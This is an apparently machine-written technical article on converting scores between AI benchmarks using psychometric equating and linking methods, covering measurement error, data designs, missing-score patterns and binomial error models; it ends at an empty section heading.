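# Converting scores between AI capability benchmarks with nonparametric latent-trait models

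## What converting a test score requires

Converting a score means working out which result on one test corresponds to a given result on another. Psychometricians, the statisticians of educational and psychological testing, have long worked on this problem. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) traces their work back to the First World War, when the US military made several versions of its Army Alpha intelligence test to prevent cheating and then had to check that they were equally hard. The same problem now arises with AI benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks ("items") with a rule for marking the answers. Many conversion methods assume that ability follows a bell curve, or that success on an item rises with ability along a curve of known form. Nonparametric methods don't assume these fixed shapes, so they rely more on the data.

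Suppose one AI model correctly answered 400 of the 500 items on a long benchmark (80%), and another correctly answered 21 of the 30 items on a short one (70%). No AI model has taken both benchmarks. Someone choosing between the two models would want to know what score on the short benchmark is equivalent to 80% on the long one.

The 80% and the 70% are observed scores, meaning the share of a benchmark's items that an AI model got right in an actual run. A second run of the short benchmark might give 19 or 23 right answers, since AI models usually generate text with some randomness, and 30 new items of the same kind would change the count again. The true score is the expected observed score over whichever repetitions the analyst is considering, such as new runs or new items. If the second AI model would average 66% over endlessly many new sets of 30 items, its true score is 66%, and the measurement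 error in its 70% is 4 percentage points.

The standard error of an observed score indicates how far it is likely to be from the true score, which is not observed. If each item is an independent draw from a large pool, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true score and n is the number of items. Substituting the observed scores for p gives about 8 points for the 30-item result and slightly under 2 for the 500-item result.

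A true score still applies to only one benchmark. The usual way to connect two benchmarks is to assume a latent trait, an unobserved quantity, such as ability, that governs the scores on both. For example, algebra skill is a latent trait if it explains why the same pupils do well on both the spring and autumn exams. A response curve gives the expected score on a benchmark or item as a function of the trait. For a benchmark of four-option questions, the curve might start at 25% for AI models that can only guess and rise towards 100% as ability increases.

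If two benchmarks depend on a single trait and both response curves always rise, the conversion function (the rule that takes a true score on one benchmark to the corresponding true score on the other) follows directly. One finds the trait level that produces the true score t on the first benchmark, then looks up the expected score at that level on the second:

c(t) = R₂(R₁⁻¹(t)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the two response curves. Say that AI models with a true score of 80% on the long benchmark have a true score of 55% on the short one. Then the AI model with 70% on the short benchmark is probably the stronger of the two, despite the lower number.

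The trait is an assumption, though, and consistent scores don't establish it. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a coding benchmark that produced very stable rankings but took its items from a popular tutorial site. The top AI models had trained on that site, so the scores measured memory of particular solutions. Truong and Koyejo (2025) add in *AI Measurement Science* that data often cannot distinguish a latent trait from a network of direct connections between items with no underlying trait.

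### Prediction, linking and equating

Linking is the general name for relating scores on one test to scores on another. In *A Framework and History for Score Linking*, Holland divides it into predicting, aligning scales and equating, and warns that people in testing have confused the three since the field began.

Prediction aims at the smallest error in guessing one test taker's score. Its simplest version is linear regression. For scores x on test X and a prediction on test Y,

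r(x) = μ_Y + ρ(σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on each test and ρ is the correlation between the two. Imagine that a group of AI models had taken both benchmarks, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 points on the long one, 50% and 20 points on the short one, and a correlation of 0.8. From 80% on the long benchmark, regression predicts 71% on the short one. Running the prediction in the other direction from 71% gives about 73%, and not the 80% it started from. The correlation pulls each prediction towards the mean, so the two directions disagree whenever the correlation is below 1. That is no defect in a forecast (US testing organisations forecast SAT admissions scores from an earlier practice test in this way), but it disqualifies regression as a table of equivalent scores. Prediction also needs test takers with scores on both tests, which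 the opening case lacks.

Aligning scales means transforming the scores so that they have the same distribution in some reference group. This always yields a table of corresponding scores, even a meaningless one. Holland's example is the SAT, whose verbal and mathematical scales had the same distribution among students tested in 1990. A student who scored higher in mathematics could conclude that it was their stronger subject, relative to that group, but using the same alignment to convert a mathematics score into a verbal score would be absurd.

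Equating is the strictest form of linking. After a successful equating, a converted score can stand in for a score on the other test for any purpose.

### The requirements for equating, and Lord's result

Psychometricians have converged on a short list of conditions for calling a conversion an equating. Moses takes the list from Holland and Dorans, who collected it from earlier work in 2006:

- Both tests measure the same construct, meaning the same underlying attribute.
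- Both are equally reliable, and preferably very reliable. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores.
- The conversion is symmetric, so that going from X to Y and back returns the original score.
- It satisfies equity: at every level of ability, it makes no difference to test takers which test they take.
- It is invariant across populations, so that any subgroup of test takers would yield the same conversion.

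Moses also requires the same measurement conditions, including instructions, timing, scoring and permitted aids. For an AI model, the counterparts would be the prompt, the time or token limit, the grading script and the permitted tools.

The difference in length alone makes the two benchmarks in the opening case fail the reliability requirement. Suppose they are equally difficult, and true scores on both average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points across AI models. Under the item-sampling assumption above, reliability is about 0.96 for the 500-item benchmark and 0.60 for the 30-item one.

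Invariance is open to a direct check. In *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (2000), Dorans and Holland proposed computing the conversion separately in each subgroup g and measuring how far the results scatter around the conversion e for everybody:

D(x) = √( Σ w_g (e_g(x) − e(x))² ) / σ_Y,

where w_g is the subgroup's share of the population. When D is large, the tests probably differ in what they measure. The table that matches the SAT with the ACT, a rival admissions test, is a good illustration. It comes out differently for women and men, and Moses puts much of the difference down to content: mathematics made up half of the SAT total in question and a quarter of the ACT total.

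Equity is the hardest condition to meet. Frederic Lord, who introduced it, wanted the choice of test to be "a matter of indifference to each examinee" (quoted in Cook and Eignor, *IRT Equating Methods*, 1991). Among test takers with any given trait level, converted scores from test X must have the same distribution as actual scores on test Y, not just the same average. Suppose a buyer requires a score of 80%, and an AI model has a true score of 70% on both a short benchmark and a long one. The AI model has about a 16% chance of passing the short benchmark by luck and almost no chance of passing the long one. The short benchmark therefore favors weak AI models over strong ones. A more sophisticated conversion can't fix this. To match the spread of the short benchmark, it would have to stretch scores around 70% by a factor of about four, which would put an AI model with a true score of 80%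 above 100%.

Lord proved in 1980 that, in general, a single conversion rule can be fully equitable only if the scores contain no measurement error or the two tests are strictly parallel, meaning so alike, item for item, that the conversion changes nothing. Real tests always have some error, so equating in this sense is impossible unless the tests are strictly parallel, in which case it is unnecessary.

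There is still some dispute over what follows from Lord's theorem. In *Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited*, van der Linden found an incorrect statistical assumption in Lord's proof but showed that the theorem still holds because test scores are discrete. (A 30-item test has 31 possible scores and a 500-item test has 501, so no one-to-one rule can make their distributions coincide.) Van der Linden also showed that the result reverses in a relaxed version of the problem, where any two tests of the same ability can be equated. In van der Linden's approach, local equating, the conversion differs from one ability level to the next, so two test takers with the same answers can receive different converted scores. Moses thinks that such adjustments probably violate other requirements on the list, including invariance. Dorans (2013), replying to an earlier statement of van der Linden's position, defended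 the requirements that position discards as useful and testable. Local equating is also difficult to apply to benchmarks because the analyst doesn't know the ability of the AI model whose score needs converting.

One can still aim for converted scores that are right on average at each true score, without matching their spread. Psychometricians call this weaker aim first-order equity. If true scores on the two tests are linearly related, applying that linear formula to observed scores achieves it exactly. If the relationship is curved, as it must be when one test is much harder and scores pile up near its floor or the other's ceiling, converted scores are slightly off on average, and the error is larger for less reliable tests. It is then cleaner to convert true scores and report the measurement error separately.

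When the tests also differ in content, even this is hard to justify, because the two scores may not reflect a single trait. The traditional fallback is a concordance, a table of comparable scores that holds for a stated group of test takers and may fail for others. Moses reports Dorans's rule of thumb, which is to make a concordance only if the two tests correlate at 0.866 or more. At that correlation, regression halves the uncertainty in predicting one score from the other. Cook and Eignor judge that no procedure can equate tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability. They complain that many practitioners believe item response theory, the family of statistical models that gives each item its own response curve, can do so.

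### Matching by rank, and matching by mean and spread

Two computations do most of the work in practice, and both begin from a population: here, the set of AI models whose scores the analyst wants to describe. Equipercentile linking treats two scores as equivalent if they have the same rank in that population. If F(x) is the proportion scoring x or lower on test X, and G is the same function for test Y, the converted score is

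e(x) = G⁻¹(F(x)).

If 80% on the long benchmark equals or exceeds the scores of nine-tenths of the population, it converts to the score with the same percentile rank on the short benchmark. The method assumes no shape for either score distribution, and the conversion can be nonlinear. With few AI models or few items, the distribution functions F and G rise in large steps, so the converted scores are coarse.

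Mean-and-standard-deviation matching, or linear linking, uses only two numbers from each distribution:

l(x) = μ_Y + (σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X).

This is the regression formula with the correlation removed, which makes the conversion symmetric. With the earlier figures (means of 60% and 50%, standard deviations of 15 and 20 points), 80% on the long benchmark becomes about 77% on the short one, and 77% converts back to 80%. However, a perfect score on the long benchmark becomes 103%, because a straight line ignores the ceiling on scores. When the distributions have the same shape, the two methods agree and linear linking is the simpler choice.

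Measurement error distorts both methods when they are applied to observed scores. In the earlier example, the two benchmarks are equally difficult, with a mean true score of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points, so the correct conversion leaves every true score unchanged. But error widens the spread of observed scores to about 13 points on the short benchmark and hardly changes it on the long one. Linear linking of the observed scores therefore converts 90% on the long benchmark to about 95% on the short one. The extra 5 points appear because the method treats noise in the short benchmark as differences between AI models. Avoiding this requires first estimating the distributions of true scores and then matching those.

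### Who takes which test

Both formulas also require that F and G describe the same population. Kolen (1988), in *Traditional Equating Methodology*, gives an example in which they don't. The mean on a 40-item test rises from 27 one year to 30 the next, with a new form of the test and a new group of students. The new form may be 3 points easier and the students no better, or the forms may be equally hard and the new students 3 points better. If d is the difference in easiness and a the difference in ability, the data determine only their sum, a + d = 3.

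In statistical terms, d is not identified, meaning that the distribution of the observable data, together with the stated assumptions, does not determine it uniquely. Testing a million more students in each year would estimate the 3 very precisely but would not narrow down the split. That requires a further assumption or a different kind of data, and each of the three standard data designs supplies one.

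In the single-group design, the same test takers take both tests, so a is zero. If they average 72 on one 100-item form and 77 on the other, Kolen concludes that the second form is 5 points easier. Human test takers tire or improve with practice, so half of them should take the forms in the opposite order. AI models make this design unusually practical. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) split large benchmarks into subsets, fitted a scale to each, and aligned the scales using AI models that had answered every subset, which is rarely feasible with people. A set of test takers with scores on both tests is called a crosswalk sample. Of the three designs, the single-group design is the only one in which the correlation between the two tests can be measured directly.

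The equivalent-groups design gives each test to a different random sample from the same population, so a is zero on average and the difference in means again reflects difficulty. Each test taker sits only one test, but the design needs larger samples because chance differences between the groups no longer cancel out.

Testing programmes often cannot arrange either, so they use an anchor instead, which is a set of common items that two groups answer. In Kolen's illustration, group A averages 72 on the first form and 65% on 20 common items, while group B averages 77 on the second form and 75% on the common items. Group B scores 10 percentage points higher on the anchor but only 5 points higher on its form, which suggests that the second form is 5 points harder. Kolen calls this reasoning a considerable oversimplification and notes that a real equating method might reach the opposite conclusion.

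The accuracy of the conversion depends heavily on whether the anchor is representative of both tests. In another of Kolen's examples, group A gets 70% of one item type and 80% of a second, and group B the reverse. On a test made up half of each type, both groups average 75%. On an anchor with three-quarters of its items from the first type, group A gets 72.5% and group B 77.5%, so the anchor shows a gap in ability that does not exist on the full test. Cook and Eignor suggest an anchor at least a fifth as long as the test. Even with a good anchor, the conversion relies on an untestable assumption about how each group would have done on the form it did not take.

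The number of test-takers also limits score conversion. Cook and Eignor report that equating the SAT with item response curves typically took 2,500 to 3,000 students per item, fewer than they would want for equipercentile linking. Truong and Koyejo collected data on 172 AI models from HELM, a Stanford suite of benchmarks, and 4,416 from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open AI models. Only the leaderboard has enough models to match the SAT samples, and many of them may be closely related.

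The opening case has no crosswalk sample and, as described, no anchor. The two scores alone don't identify any part of the conversion. If many other AI models have also taken each benchmark, the only remaining option is to treat the two sets of AI models as equivalent groups from one population. But nobody assigned AI models to the benchmarks at random. If the short benchmark is newer and mostly recent AI models have taken it, a score of 70% may rank in the middle of a strong group. Matching by rank would then convert it to a middling score among the weaker AI models that took the long benchmark.

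## Choosing the target and checking which AI models took which benchmark

An "equivalent" score can mean several things. In the earlier example, 80% on the long benchmark converted to 71% on the short one by regression and to 77% by matching means and spreads. Before choosing a method, the analyst therefore has to decide what to estimate and then check whether the available scores can support that estimate.

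### What to estimate

A conversion function between true scores is the right target for moving a standard from one benchmark to another. Suppose a buyer requires 80% on the long benchmark and wants an equally strict requirement on the short one. If scores on both follow bell curves, about 9% of the AI models in the earlier example reach 80% on the long benchmark. The same share reach 77% on the short one, so that is the equivalent requirement. If the buyer used the regression figure of 71% instead, 14% would pass. The same target works for comparing AI models that took different benchmarks, as in the opening case, and for continuing a record of progress after evaluators replace a benchmark.

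By contrast, someone deciding whether to pay for an evaluation wants a forecast of the most likely observed score for a particular AI model. Regression's pull towards the mean is an advantage here, and the prediction can use anything else known about the AI model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built a forecaster of this kind, BenchPress, which fills the gaps in a table of published scores. When they hid known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. They aim only to predict roughly what an AI model will score, and they warn that the forecasts extrapolate from published scores, which differ in prompts and settings. A controlled rerun might give a different score.

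Forecasters also need to say which true score they mean. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) defines it as the score on all of a benchmark's questions, which the score on a subset estimates. That definition suits someone who wants to save money by running fewer questions, but a buyer who cares about performance on new questions of the same kind needs the broader definition from the earlier examples.

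With dozens of benchmarks, giving each AI model a position on a common scale is often more convenient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this to compare AI models that share no benchmark and to measure the pace of progress, which it put at 0.55 units a year for the most capable systems. Ranking AI models requires only the correct order, but measuring pace requires an interval scale, on which a unit means the same everywhere. The research group Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, and according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive at any level. That property depends on the assumed shape of the response curves. Converting a position on the scale into a benchmark score requires that benchmark's response curve.

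### Drawing the table of scores

The data for all these targets fit into a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, which filled about 19% of the table's 6,802 cells. That is an average of about 7 scores per AI model and 35 per benchmark.

The fill rate depends on which AI models and benchmarks the analyst has already dropped. Ho and colleagues dropped every AI model with three or fewer scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with 188 AI models and 316 benchmarks, with only 7.6% of the cells filled. Requiring at least 15 scores per AI model and 8 per benchmark left 84 AI models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Stricter limits (20 and 12) would have raised this to 47.8% but left only 41 AI models. Each filter also changes the population of AI models, because those with many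 scores tend to be the famous ones.

The pattern of filled cells matters more than their number. Moses sets out the standard data designs as small tables, with a tick for each test that a group took, and a table of benchmark scores can be sorted in the same way. Imagine 25 AI models and four benchmarks:

| Group of AI models | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C | Benchmark D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
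| 12 older AI models | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 9 newer AI models | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 4 robotics systems | | | | ✓ |

Twelve AI models took both benchmark A and benchmark B, and nine took both B and C. No AI model took both A and C, but B can serve as an anchor between them. Benchmark D has no link to the other three because no AI model took both D and one of them.

For any pair of benchmarks, the analyst should count how many AI models took both, only one, or neither. If the scores of Ho and colleagues were spread at random across AI models and benchmarks, two benchmarks would share about seven AI models on average. The actual scores cluster, so some pairs share many more and others share none. When Ho and colleagues compared their benchmarks with a separate measure of the length of tasks an AI model can complete, 20 of the 38 benchmarks shared fewer than five AI models with it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos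 found that pairs of benchmarks often shared only 5 to 12 AI models.

Such small overlaps make even the correlation between two benchmarks uncertain. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of 17 benchmarks, with each pair sharing at least five AI models. If a correlation of 0.73 came from only five models, the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.4 and 0.98. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) calls an earlier BenchPress table "estimation-limited" for this reason.

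### Why the benchmarks must be connected

The table can be redrawn as a network, with a line between each AI model and every benchmark it has a score on. Two benchmarks are connected if a path of these lines joins them. You can find everything connected to a benchmark by marking every AI model that took it, then every other benchmark those AI models took, and repeating until there is nothing new to mark. Any AI model or benchmark left unmarked belongs to a separate block.

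Scores alone cannot place separate blocks on one scale. In the statistical model of Ho and colleagues, a score depends on the difference between an AI model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty within a block leaves these differences unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Labour economists meet the same problem when they separate the effect of workers on wages from the effect of firms. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026) shows that each connected block needs its own arbitrary zero point. For tables of right and wrong answers with missing entries, *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix* (2021) also requires a connected network, and otherwise allows conclusions only within a connected block.

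Software may not warn that a table of scores splits into separate blocks, with no models or benchmarks in common. Ho and colleagues use one benchmark, WinoGrande, to set the zero and unit of their scale, and they add a small penalty on large parameter values. If their table had two separate blocks, the penalty would still determine positions for both, and the result would look like an ordinary ranking.

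A single shared AI model is technically enough to connect two blocks. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (2016) uses the example of two teachers, who are linked if at least one student has had both. But if the only AI model linking two benchmarks is unusually good at coding, that strength shifts every comparison between the blocks.

Nonparametric conversion needs still more overlap. When the response curves have a known form, a few shared AI models can fix the remaining unknowns. Without a known form, an AI model with true scores of 62% and 40% on two benchmarks fixes only one point of the conversion function, which can rise in any way on either side of that point. The shared AI models must therefore cover the whole range of scores the analyst wants to convert. Alternatively, the analyst can assume that the AI models on the two benchmarks come from the same population, but the conversion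 then depends entirely on how AI models came to have scores on each benchmark.

### Why the filled cells are not a random sample

Blank cells in a benchmark table are rarely accidental, partly because evaluators stop using benchmarks that have become too easy. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top AI models score close to its apparent ceiling and their scores are statistically indistinguishable. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks studied were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. Old benchmarks therefore have scores mostly for older, weaker AI models, while new benchmarks have scores mostly for recent, stronger ones.

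Developers also choose what to publish. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports from major developers. Outsiders seldom check the results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that 98.2% of the pairs of AI model and benchmark in its collection had scores from only one party. Among the groups of results that came from several organisations, 52% had scores that differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

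Selective publication distorts the published scores as well as affecting which scores are missing. If an AI model has a true score of 60% on a 30-item benchmark, and its developer publishes the result only if it is 60% or higher, the published results would average about 66%. Epoch AI accepts that developers may cherry-pick, so to reduce the bias it adds its own evaluations and those of independent leaderboards, which are published whatever the outcome. It is hard to say how much of the public record is exposed to this problem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say in one place that about half of their scores came from the AI model's own developer, and in another that about four-fifths did.

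Independent evaluators also prefer to test some AI models over others. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI staff say they prioritize frontier systems, the most capable of their time, and that coverage of smaller AI models is patchier. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 AI models in the current index. The index leaves out AI models released before 2023 because their scores are too sparse.

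Many methods for incomplete tables assume that scores are "missing at random", meaning that, given the scores in the table, whether a cell is blank doesn't depend on the score that would have filled it. A developer who withholds a poor result violates this assumption. Hiding some published scores and predicting them, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos did, doesn't test it, because every hidden score is one that somebody chose to publish.

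### Which covariates could make the groups comparable

Suppose that different AI models took two benchmarks. A conversion may still be possible if the analyst can account for the differences between the groups. Wilkins-Reeves, Chen and Chan (2021), in *Data Harmonization via Regularized Nonparametric Mixing Distribution Estimation*, faced this problem in dementia research. A US database of patients changed its cognitive tests in 2015, so researchers had to convert between old and new scores from different people. Their assumption is

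A ⫫ (Ω, Y, Z) | X,

where ⫫ means "is independent of". A records which test a person took, Ω is the person's rank in ability, Y and Z are the scores on the old and new tests (only one of which the researchers see), and X is a set of covariates, or background characteristics. In AI terms, among AI models with the same covariates, knowing which benchmark somebody ran gives no further clue to ability or to the score on either benchmark.

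Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues argue that this is plausible for their data because the date of the switch had nothing to do with any individual patient's ability. The argument applies poorly to AI because frontier models change a great deal in two years, while a 75-year-old tested in 2016 is much like one tested in 2014. Ho and colleagues estimate an annual gain about equal to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

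The covariates therefore have to include release date. This works only if each period includes AI models that took each benchmark. If evaluators drop the old benchmark as soon as the new one appears, there are no AI models of the same age to compare across the two benchmarks, and the analyst can only extrapolate. Release date also doesn't distinguish a large AI model from a small one released the same day.

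Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, can help with that. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. They also estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year (with a range from no change to fiftyfold), so compute is informative only together with the release date. Training compute is often unknown for closed AI models, especially recent ones, and dropping those models would remove many of the most capable ones.

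The developer matters because companies have different strengths. In Ho and colleagues' data, several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A developer that knows its strengths may choose benchmarks that suit them. But many developers have too few AI models to compare separately. Three of the 13 developers in the BenchPress table have only one.

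An AI model's score can change with its reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. Epoch AI takes the highest score on each benchmark across settings, so one row may combine a high-effort result on one benchmark with a low-effort result on another. Giving each setting its own row is safer for a conversion, because all the scores in a row then come from the same setting.

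Grouping AI models by all four covariates leaves too few models in each group. Four release periods, three levels of compute, five developers and two reasoning settings make 120 groups for 179 models. A propensity score reduces the covariates to one number, the estimated probability that a test taker took one test and not the other. *Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating* (2024) uses these scores to sort test takers into comparable groups or to reweight them. *Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026) includes covariates directly in the score distributions, and also needs an assumption to identify the unobserved distributions.

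Neither technique can adjust for information the analyst doesn't have, such as a developer's unpublished results. The assumption is therefore fairly credible for a leaderboard that tests every major AI model released in a certain period, but much less credible for scores that developers chose to publish.

### What an anchor benchmark leaves unknown

A score on a third benchmark that both groups took is usually a better guide to ability than release date or compute. This is the anchor design, and San Martín and González (2022), in *A Critical View on the NEAT Equating Design*, worked out how much it depends on assumptions. (NEAT stands for "nonequivalent groups with anchor test".)

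In this design, one group takes test X and the anchor (Z = 1), and the other takes test Y and the anchor (Z = 0). Matching scores by rank requires the distribution of both tests in the combined population. For test X, the proportion scoring x or lower is

F_X(x) = P(X ≤ x | Z = 1) P(Z = 1) + P(X ≤ x | Z = 0) P(Z = 0).

The data supply everything except how the test takers who took Y would have scored on X, which is the distribution P(X ≤ x | Z = 0), and how those who took X would have scored on Y.

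The usual solution is to assume that, among test takers with the same anchor score, both groups would have the same distribution of scores on X, and likewise on Y. Statisticians call this strong ignorability. It allows the analyst to take the X scores seen at each anchor score a and reweight them to the combined population:

F_X(x) = Σ_a P(X ≤ x | Z = 1, A = a) P(A = a).

No data from the design can refute this assumption, because it concerns scores that don't exist. A common alternative, chain equating, converts X to the anchor in one group and the anchor to Y in the other. It also relies on an untestable assumption, that each conversion would be the same in the other group. Holland, von Davier and colleagues (2006) point out in *Testing the Untestable Assumptions of the Chain and Poststratification Equating Methods* that because neither assumption can be tested, it is difficult to say which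 method is more correct, if either is.

San Martín and González then ask what remains without any such assumption. The unknown proportion must lie between 0 and 1, so

P(X ≤ x | Z = 1) P(Z = 1) ≤ F_X(x) ≤ P(X ≤ x | Z = 1) P(Z = 1) + P(Z = 0).

The width of this interval is P(Z = 0), the share of test takers who did not take X. The width for Y is P(Z = 1), so the two widths add up to 1. Suppose that 60 AI models took benchmark X, 40 took Y, and half of the 60 scored 70% or lower. Then between 30% and 70% of all 100 models would score 70% or lower on X. The median on X could be anywhere from the 17th to the 83rd percentile of the observed X scores, and the median on Y could be any score. Adding more AI models in the same proportions would not narrow these intervals.

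The anchor helps less than one might expect, because conditioning on it can narrow one interval only by widening the other. For example, if 80% of the AI models with a certain anchor score took Y, the interval for X at that score is 0.8 wide and the interval for Y is 0.2 wide. In a textbook dataset with 1,655 people on one form and 1,638 on the other, each interval covers about half of the possible range. Assuming strong ignorability reduces each interval to a single value.

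These worst-case bounds allow for the possibility that every AI model that took Y would score zero on X, however well it did on the anchor. Few analysts would take that possibility seriously, but the bounds are useful because they show how much of a precise-looking conversion comes from assumptions.

A weaker assumption can narrow the interval without reducing it to a single value. In the science section of a Chilean university entrance test, applicants chose between physics, chemistry and biology forms, which shared 54 of their 80 items. San Martín and González assume that applicants chose the form on which they were likely to score higher. The width of the interval for F_X(t) then falls from P(Z = 0) to P(Y > t, Z = 0). If 40 of 100 AI models took Y and 4 of those scored above t, the width would fall from 0.40 to 0.04.

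The assumption compares raw scores on the two tests, which makes sense only if the tests are about equally hard. It may therefore fail for developers, even though they also choose tests that flatter them. A developer may proudly publish 20% on a very hard benchmark and omit the 95% its AI model would get on an easy one.

### Running the same AI models on both benchmarks

The single-group design avoids these assumptions, and AI evaluators can often switch to it later by running the AI models on the benchmarks they haven't taken. In the opening case, the simplest solution is to run the second AI model on the 500-item benchmark, so that both AI models have scores on the same test and no conversion is necessary. A crosswalk sample is worthwhile when one of the AI models is unavailable or there are many scores to convert.

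The crosswalk sample should cover the full range of ability. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues had a small crosswalk sample for checking their conversions, but it included only cognitively normal people, so it offered little evidence about patients with dementia. A sample of only frontier AI models would likewise offer little evidence about weaker models. To avoid this, the evaluator can sort the available models into bands by their scores on a third benchmark and draw some at random from each band. To prevent selective reporting, the evaluator should fix the list of models before seeing any results and publish every result.

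The number of AI models needed depends on how much scores differ between equally able ones. If their scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 8 points, from measurement error and specialisation together, it takes about 27 AI models at a given ability level to estimate their average score to within 3 points (with 95% confidence). They should come from several developers, since 27 variants of one AI model would share the same strengths and weaknesses. The target also determines how the scores are analysed. Averaging the short-benchmark scores of all AI models that got about 80% on the long benchmark produces a forecast, while a conversion function requires a correction for measurement error in both benchmarks' scores.

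Cost limits the size of such a sample. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) ran five AI models on six benchmarks of professional and scientific tasks for about $10,000, or roughly $330 per model per benchmark. At that price, running 30 models on two benchmarks would cost about $20,000. Short question-and-answer benchmarks should be much cheaper.

Some cells can't be filled because developers withdraw old closed AI models, and outsiders can then no longer run them. In the BenchPress table, 47 of the 82 AI models with a known release status are closed. The AI models still available may not be representative of the withdrawn ones, particularly if most of those still available are open. Filling cells for private benchmarks, whose items only the owner can see, requires the owner's cooperation, though only 4 of the 60 benchmarks in the study by Akhtar and colleagues were private.

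Changes in the evaluation setup are a more common obstacle. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the main tiers of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and now prefers scores from a second version. A crosswalk sample run on the new version doesn't directly apply to scores from the old one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that different testing software can move a score by more than 5 points even when the items are the same. For AI agents, Krsteski and colleagues treat the scaffold, the software through which an AI model takes actions, as part of the system being tested.

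An old setup often can't be reconstructed, since 96.5% of the results that Reuel and colleagues examined lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. It is better to run both benchmarks again under one documented setup and include some AI models that already have published scores. If those models score 6 points higher in the new runs than in the published results, the analyst has to allow for that difference before converting a published score of 80%.

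## Modelling the error in a benchmark score

If a rerun of a benchmark gives a score 6 points above the published one, the setup may have changed, but scores also vary when the setup stays the same. To recover true scores from observed ones, an analyst needs to know how large this variation usually is. A measurement model describes it by giving the probability of each observed score for an AI model with a given true score.

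### What a repetition would change

The size of the measurement error depends on which repetitions the analyst has in mind. Several things can change from one repetition to the next:

| Source of error | What a repetition would vary | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Items | A new set of questions of the same kind | More items |
| Random sampling of answers | A new run on the same questions | More runs or more items |
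| Prompt | The wording or format of the instructions | Several prompts |
| Scaffold and computing resources | The agent software, time limit or memory | Several setups |
| Grader | The person or AI model that marks the answers | Several graders |

Suppose an AI model averages 64% with one prompt and 56% with another, and a run with the first prompt gives 62%. If the buyer will always use the first prompt, the true score is 64% and the error is −2 points. If the buyer will use both prompts equally often, the true score is 60% and the error is +2 points.

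Classical test theory, which dates from the early 20th century, treats an observed score as a true score plus an error that averages zero and is unrelated to the true score. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that this fits AI models badly, because a rephrased question or a new system prompt shifts their performance systematically. They add a term for each kind of shift:

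φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ.

Here φᵢ is the result on item i, θᵢ is the AI model's underlying performance on it, and εᵢ is random error. The other terms are the effects of the phrasing xᵢ, the context c, and settings h such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the AI model picks each word. Benchmark authors usually write only one phrasing of each question, so s(xᵢ) is the same in every run and rerunning the benchmark does not average it out.

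If the scaffold counts as part of the system being tested, as in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a new scaffold changes the true score and adds no error. The effect of computing resources is easier to overlook. In Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and the least resources. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since recalibrated the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0 to levels that no longer affect the scores.

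The analyst also has to decide whether to treat the questions as a fixed set or as a sample of all similar questions. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the true score on the fixed set benchmark accuracy and the true score on all similar questions generalized accuracy. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

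### The binomial measurement model

The simplest measurement model treats each item as an independent draw from a large pool. If an AI model with true score p answers n items once each, the probability of y right answers is

P(Y = y | p) = C(n, y) pʸ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ,

where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose which y items are right. This is the binomial distribution, and it leads to the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) from the opening example. At a true score of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.022 with 500 items and 0.089 with 30.

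The number of right answers on n freshly drawn items is binomial even if the items differ in difficulty. If some items in the pool are easy and others impossible, a randomly drawn item still has an overall chance p of a right answer.

With few items, the analyst should use the binomial probabilities directly. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the shortcut below a few hundred items. If an AI model gets all 30 items right, the shortcut gives a standard error of zero, even though an AI model with a true score of 95% would get all 30 right about a fifth of the time.

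### Reruns on a fixed set of items

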